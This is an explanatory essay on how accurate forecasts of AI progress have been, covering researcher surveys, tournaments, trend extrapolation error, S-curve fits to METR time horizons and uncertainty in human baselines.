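*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey of 296 researchers, most of whom answered in late 2019. They expected a machine-written bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. (The table's date of 2046 comes from one question format only.) They also gave earlier dates for assembling any LEGO set and composing a top-forty song. The bestseller forecast can't be scored until 2034, but the earlier date looks sensible because AI managed other language tasks sooner than forecast.

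The same researchers hardly changed their date for human-level AI, moving it from 2058 to 2060, although they now expected several of the individual tasks sooner. Among the 49 people who answered both surveys, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, but in such a small group that shift could be chance. The stability of the date is therefore poor evidence that it is accurate. The question format again affected the answers more than three years of AI research did. People who named years for given probabilities had timelines 57% shorter than people who gave probabilities for given years, so a 40-year wait in the second format would be about 17 years in the first.

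The projected dates soon stopped being stable. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between surveys in 2022 and 2023. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Because the two dates for outperforming people are 13 years apart, at least one must be wrong by six and a half years or more.

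The 2022 survey also makes the good result of 2016 look partly like luck. One reader of its data noticed that researchers still placed several tasks about five years away, although ChatGPT could do them a few months later. AI could already do at least one of them when the survey took place.

### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

Brundage gave himself a Brier score of 0.22 for his 2017 forecasts. That score includes one forecast he had decided not to count because it depended on a breakthrough that never came. Without it, seven of his 11 forecasts were right and the score is 0.21.

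Brundage did best where he could extrapolate a numerical trend. His three forecasts of Atari scores all came true and had a Brier score of 0.12 (lower is better). The other eight, of which four came true, scored 0.25. One of those eight was a 95% forecast that nobody would build human-level AI that year, which he called a freebie. Without it, the remaining seven scored 0.28, worse than if he had answered 50% every time. One of the forecasts that failed gave a 70% chance of an impressive result in transfer learning, in which a program applies what it learned on one task to another. Brundage concluded that he had relied on the "hotness" of the subject, and that researchers also crowd into a subject because it is hard.

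Most of his questions were close to 50-50, so even if his stated confidence levels had all been exactly right, he could have expected a score of about 0.19. His actual score was near 0.25, about what guessing would produce. His confidence levels add up to 7.75 correct forecasts, and he got seven.

All four failures overestimated progress, partly because several forecasts set a minimum score but no maximum, so they could not have underestimated it. The three successes are weak evidence that extrapolation works, since all were forecasts one year ahead and two concerned the same median. Extrapolation has broader support from other technologies. Luke Muehlhauser, writing for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2016, cites Mullins's 2012 review of past technology forecasts, which suggested that quantitative trend analysis is usually more accurate than expert judgement.

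### Tournaments and recent forecasts

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. The participants answered 172 questions, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. By mid-2025, 38 of these questions, on topics from renewable energy to AI benchmarks, had resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

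Both groups underestimated AI progress. Longterm Wiki, which summarises the institute's results, reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, while experts gave 24.6%. For a yes-or-no question, those probabilities correspond to Brier scores of about 0.82 and 0.57.

These averages make the forecasts look worse than they were if the questions had many possible answers. A forecaster who divides 100% evenly among ten ranges of benchmark scores will give the correct range only 10%, whatever the result. Scores on AI benchmarks also tend to rise together, so several misses may come from one mistaken belief about the pace of progress. The comparison between the groups is more reliable because both forecast the same outcomes. The experts gave those outcomes two and a half times the probability that the other group did.

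Forecasts made in 2026 have also underestimated progress. In mid-January a METR researcher published predictions for the year, and within weeks wrote that those for software engineering already felt much too conservative. A machine-written news item from gentic.news, *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End*, offers weaker evidence. It reports that in early May superforecasters predicted METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times in five, would be three to four hours at the end of the year. Claude Mythos reached that level the same month.

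A simple extrapolation was more accurate. In November 2026, the highest score on Epoch AI's index was six points above the trend since 2024, or about five months ahead of it.

### How the error grows with distance

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how large the error of such an extrapolation should be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat progress as a random walk with drift:

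this year's level = last year's level + average gain + noise

The noise accumulates, so a lucky or unlucky year shifts the whole later path up or down. If the yearly noise has standard deviation K, the accumulated noise over τ years has variance K²τ.

The forecaster also has to estimate the average gain from the past. With m yearly changes to learn from, that estimate has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies the estimated gain by τ, so its error adds K²τ²/m. Together:

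forecast variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose a chess program's rating rises by an average of 50 Elo points a year, with yearly noise of 40 points, and a forecaster uses 20 years of data to project the rating ten years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is 40² × (10 + 100/20) = 24,000, so the standard error is about 155 points, or about three years of progress. If the trend line reaches the human champion's rating in ten years, the forecaster should expect the real date to be within three years of the projected one about two thirds of the time, and within six years about 95% of the time.

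With only five yearly changes on record, the standard error rises to 219 points. The forecaster must also estimate K from those five changes, which doubles the expected squared error and raises the total standard error to about 310 points, or six years. When a forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back, most of the error comes from not knowing the true slope.

The usual way of fitting a line leaves out much of this uncertainty because it assumes that each year's deviation is temporary and the rating always returns to the same line. With 40 points of such scatter and the same 20 years of data, the standard error ten years ahead would be only about 50 points, or one year of progress.

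Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. From each point in the past, they used only the previous six years of data to forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts to check. The errors grew the further ahead they forecast, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good years tended to follow good years, so the errors built up faster than they would have if each year's shock were independent. With the correlation that best matched their data, the standard error in the chess example rises from 155 to about 208 points, or just over four years.

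They also found that technologies that improve faster are noisier. For the fast ones, K was roughly 0.8 times the yearly gain, the same ratio as in the chess example. Faster progress therefore does not make the date of a crossing ten years away any easier to predict. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, they found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast, but they had little data.

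These tests probably make extrapolation look more reliable than it would be for AI. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole record, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Costs can also keep falling for decades, whereas benchmark scores cannot rise above 100%.

Progress can also be projected from an input instead of from time. A common example is Wright's law, in which costs fall as cumulative production grows. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that forecasts from production and forecasts from time usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. This suggests that projecting AI progress from computing power instead of time would not remove most of the error, though nobody has run the same test on AI benchmarks.

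### Where an S-curve levels off

The random walk has no ceiling. Many technologies follow an S-curve instead, which looks exponential at first, bends at a midpoint and then levels off. If t is the time measured in early doubling times, the curve is

level = ceiling / (1 + 2^(midpoint − t))

Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the level is almost exactly ceiling × 2^(t − midpoint). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling later leaves the early part of the curve practically the same, so early data can only determine that product.

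The table shows two S-curves and an exponential that double every year at first. The lower S-curve has its midpoint in year 10, and the higher one just after year 13.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 20 | 24 | 25 |
| 10 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 12 | 80 | 286 | 400 |
| 15 | 97 | 762 | 3,200 |

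In year 6 the two S-curves differ by about 5%. If human-level performance is a score of 90, the higher curve reaches it in year 10 and the lower curve in year 13. If it is 120, the higher curve reaches it midway through year 10 and the lower curve never does.

METR (2026) estimates that its time horizons are usually uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction. With errors that large, a forecaster could hardly distinguish these two curves before year 10, when the lower one is already halfway to its ceiling.

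In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and found a midpoint of 6 June 2025. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, and GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of 2.3 hours, which implies a ceiling of less than about five hours. By May 2026 METR had tested Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to exceed 16 hours, so the curve failed within a year.

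Their second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning:

horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + weight × reasoning ability)

The fitted S-curves reach their midpoints in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and her co-authors prove, for a simplified version of their model, that a product of S-curves with staggered midpoints keeps growing exponentially until the last one starts to level off, because each new technology takes over as the one before it slows down. If they are right, extending a straight line from past data means assuming that innovations as large as reasoning will keep arriving.

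This model and METR's exponential trend agree until about 3 July 2026, after which the exponential keeps rising and the model's curve flattens. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible and do not claim to have shown that a plateau is coming. Their single S-curve fits the past horizons much more closely than METR's line does, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But it has an extra parameter, and they fitted it to the raw horizons, which gives the few newest models the most weight. METR fitted the logarithms instead. METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no slowdown and small differences in early data lead to "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

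METR's tasks had become too easy by July 2026, when a real test of the two curves should have begun. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable. Even so, Mythos was well above both curves. Doubling GPT-5's 2.3 hours every seven months gives less than six hours by May 2026. Other measures have not levelled off since July either, and Epoch AI's index reached a new record in November.

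Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, accept that growth has been exponential but question whether each doubling is equally hard to achieve. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task is for AI, and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

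Leading models crossed most of that flat stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1-preview in September 2024. If the estimate is right, METR's chart overstates progress in those 18 months compared with later gains by the same factor, and a slowdown after 2024 is less likely because models have since been on the steeper part.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Every method described so far relies on past scores that rise. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often reliable for tasks AI already does passably but fails for those it can't do at all. His main example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities that mattered most nine years later.

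Erdil makes the same criticism of economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add about 0.7% to economic output in ten years. The estimate starts from the 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, that language models could affect. Automation would be profitable for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, and would cut their cost by about 15%. Erdil finds this a reasonable estimate of the effect of a slightly better language model, but objects that it leaves out tasks that AI will learn to do during those ten years.

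For such tasks he would start from the human brain, which proves that a solution exists. He estimates that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and so about 10^24 by the age of 30. AI companies can already afford that much, so what they lack must be a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one with at most 10^45 operations. Developers have used between 10^26 and 10^30 so far, and Erdil expects this total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which is three powers of ten. If the amount needed is equally likely to be at any power of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, then

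chance of success by 2030 = 3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong. He then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

Results elsewhere support his criticism of extrapolation. Scores on Montezuma's Revenge stayed near zero until someone found a better exploration method, and general models went from under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 to almost 100% in less than six months. Researchers' 2016 forecasts were least accurate for mathematics, where AI had the most to learn.

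But when extrapolation fails, progress can come later than projected, though Erdil tends to assume it comes sooner. Folding laundry was also beyond AI in 2016, and AI still couldn't do it by the projected date. Driverless cars arrived later than nearly everyone in the industry had promised. Ng's table is also a selected example, because Erdil looks back at it knowing which missing abilities became important. The 2016 survey gives a fairer sample, because the researchers chose their probabilities beforehand. They gave 24 tasks less than an even chance of happening by 2023. Their probabilities implied that about four would happen, and six did. This small error is in the direction Erdil expects, but it could be chance.

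Erdil's alternative has no better record. Muehlhauser placed very little weight on forecasts based on when computers will match the brain's computing power, because estimates of that power differ by many orders of magnitude and nobody knows how much software must improve. Erdil's 20% estimate depends almost entirely on the limits he chose. If 10^35 operations were certain to be enough, the same calculation would give 60%.

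The line between what AI can and can't do also depends on the measure. Ho and colleagues used an S-shaped formula to combine benchmarks. If the slope is 2 and a model's capability starts two units below a test's difficulty and rises by one unit a year, the formula gives yearly scores of 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. A straight line through the first two scores reaches 98% after nine and a half years, but the model gets there in four. A forecaster who fitted the S-shaped formula to the same two scores would get the date right, because the maximum test score is known to be 100%.

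A near-zero score on a test can still be useful if other tests show that the model's general capability is rising. But someone must have built a test for the task and know how hard it is compared with the other tests. Erdil points out that remote work and robotics had no good benchmarks in early 2025.

### When the human baseline is uncertain

A crossing date also depends on the human score, which has its own error. If the two errors are independent, their variances add. In the chess example, an uncertainty of 100 points in where the human champion belongs on the computers' scale raises the standard error from 155 to 184 points, or from 3.1 to 3.7 years. The increase is modest because the uncertainty about the program over ten years is larger. For a program one year from the baseline, the same 100 points would be the main source of error.

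An error in the human times shifts projected dates more when machines are improving slowly. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hired knew less about each task than someone doing similar work in their job. According to Nguyen and Fithian, an expert set the time for 29% of the tasks because METR had no usable measurement. If skilled people needed half as long for every task, all the horizons would halve, and machines would reach any given horizon one doubling time later. That delay would be four to seven months for software and about 20 months for Tesla's driving software.

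If human times are overestimated only for the longest tasks, the slope of the trend changes as well. Between GPT-3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled almost 11 times in 66 months, or once every 6.1 months. If the last of those doublings came from overestimated human times, the true doubling time is 6.7 months.

Comparing success rates directly is far more sensitive to assumptions about human performance. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so this method finds the task length at which they begin to do better than the model. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from this calculation for Claude Opus 4.5. That horizon is more than 800,000 years, which would mean Claude had caught up with people on METR's tasks. If well-paid, motivated people did about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks, the result would fall to 35.9 minutes,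 and Claude would still be far behind. The result changes this much because the two success curves are almost parallel, so a small shift in one moves their crossing point a long way.
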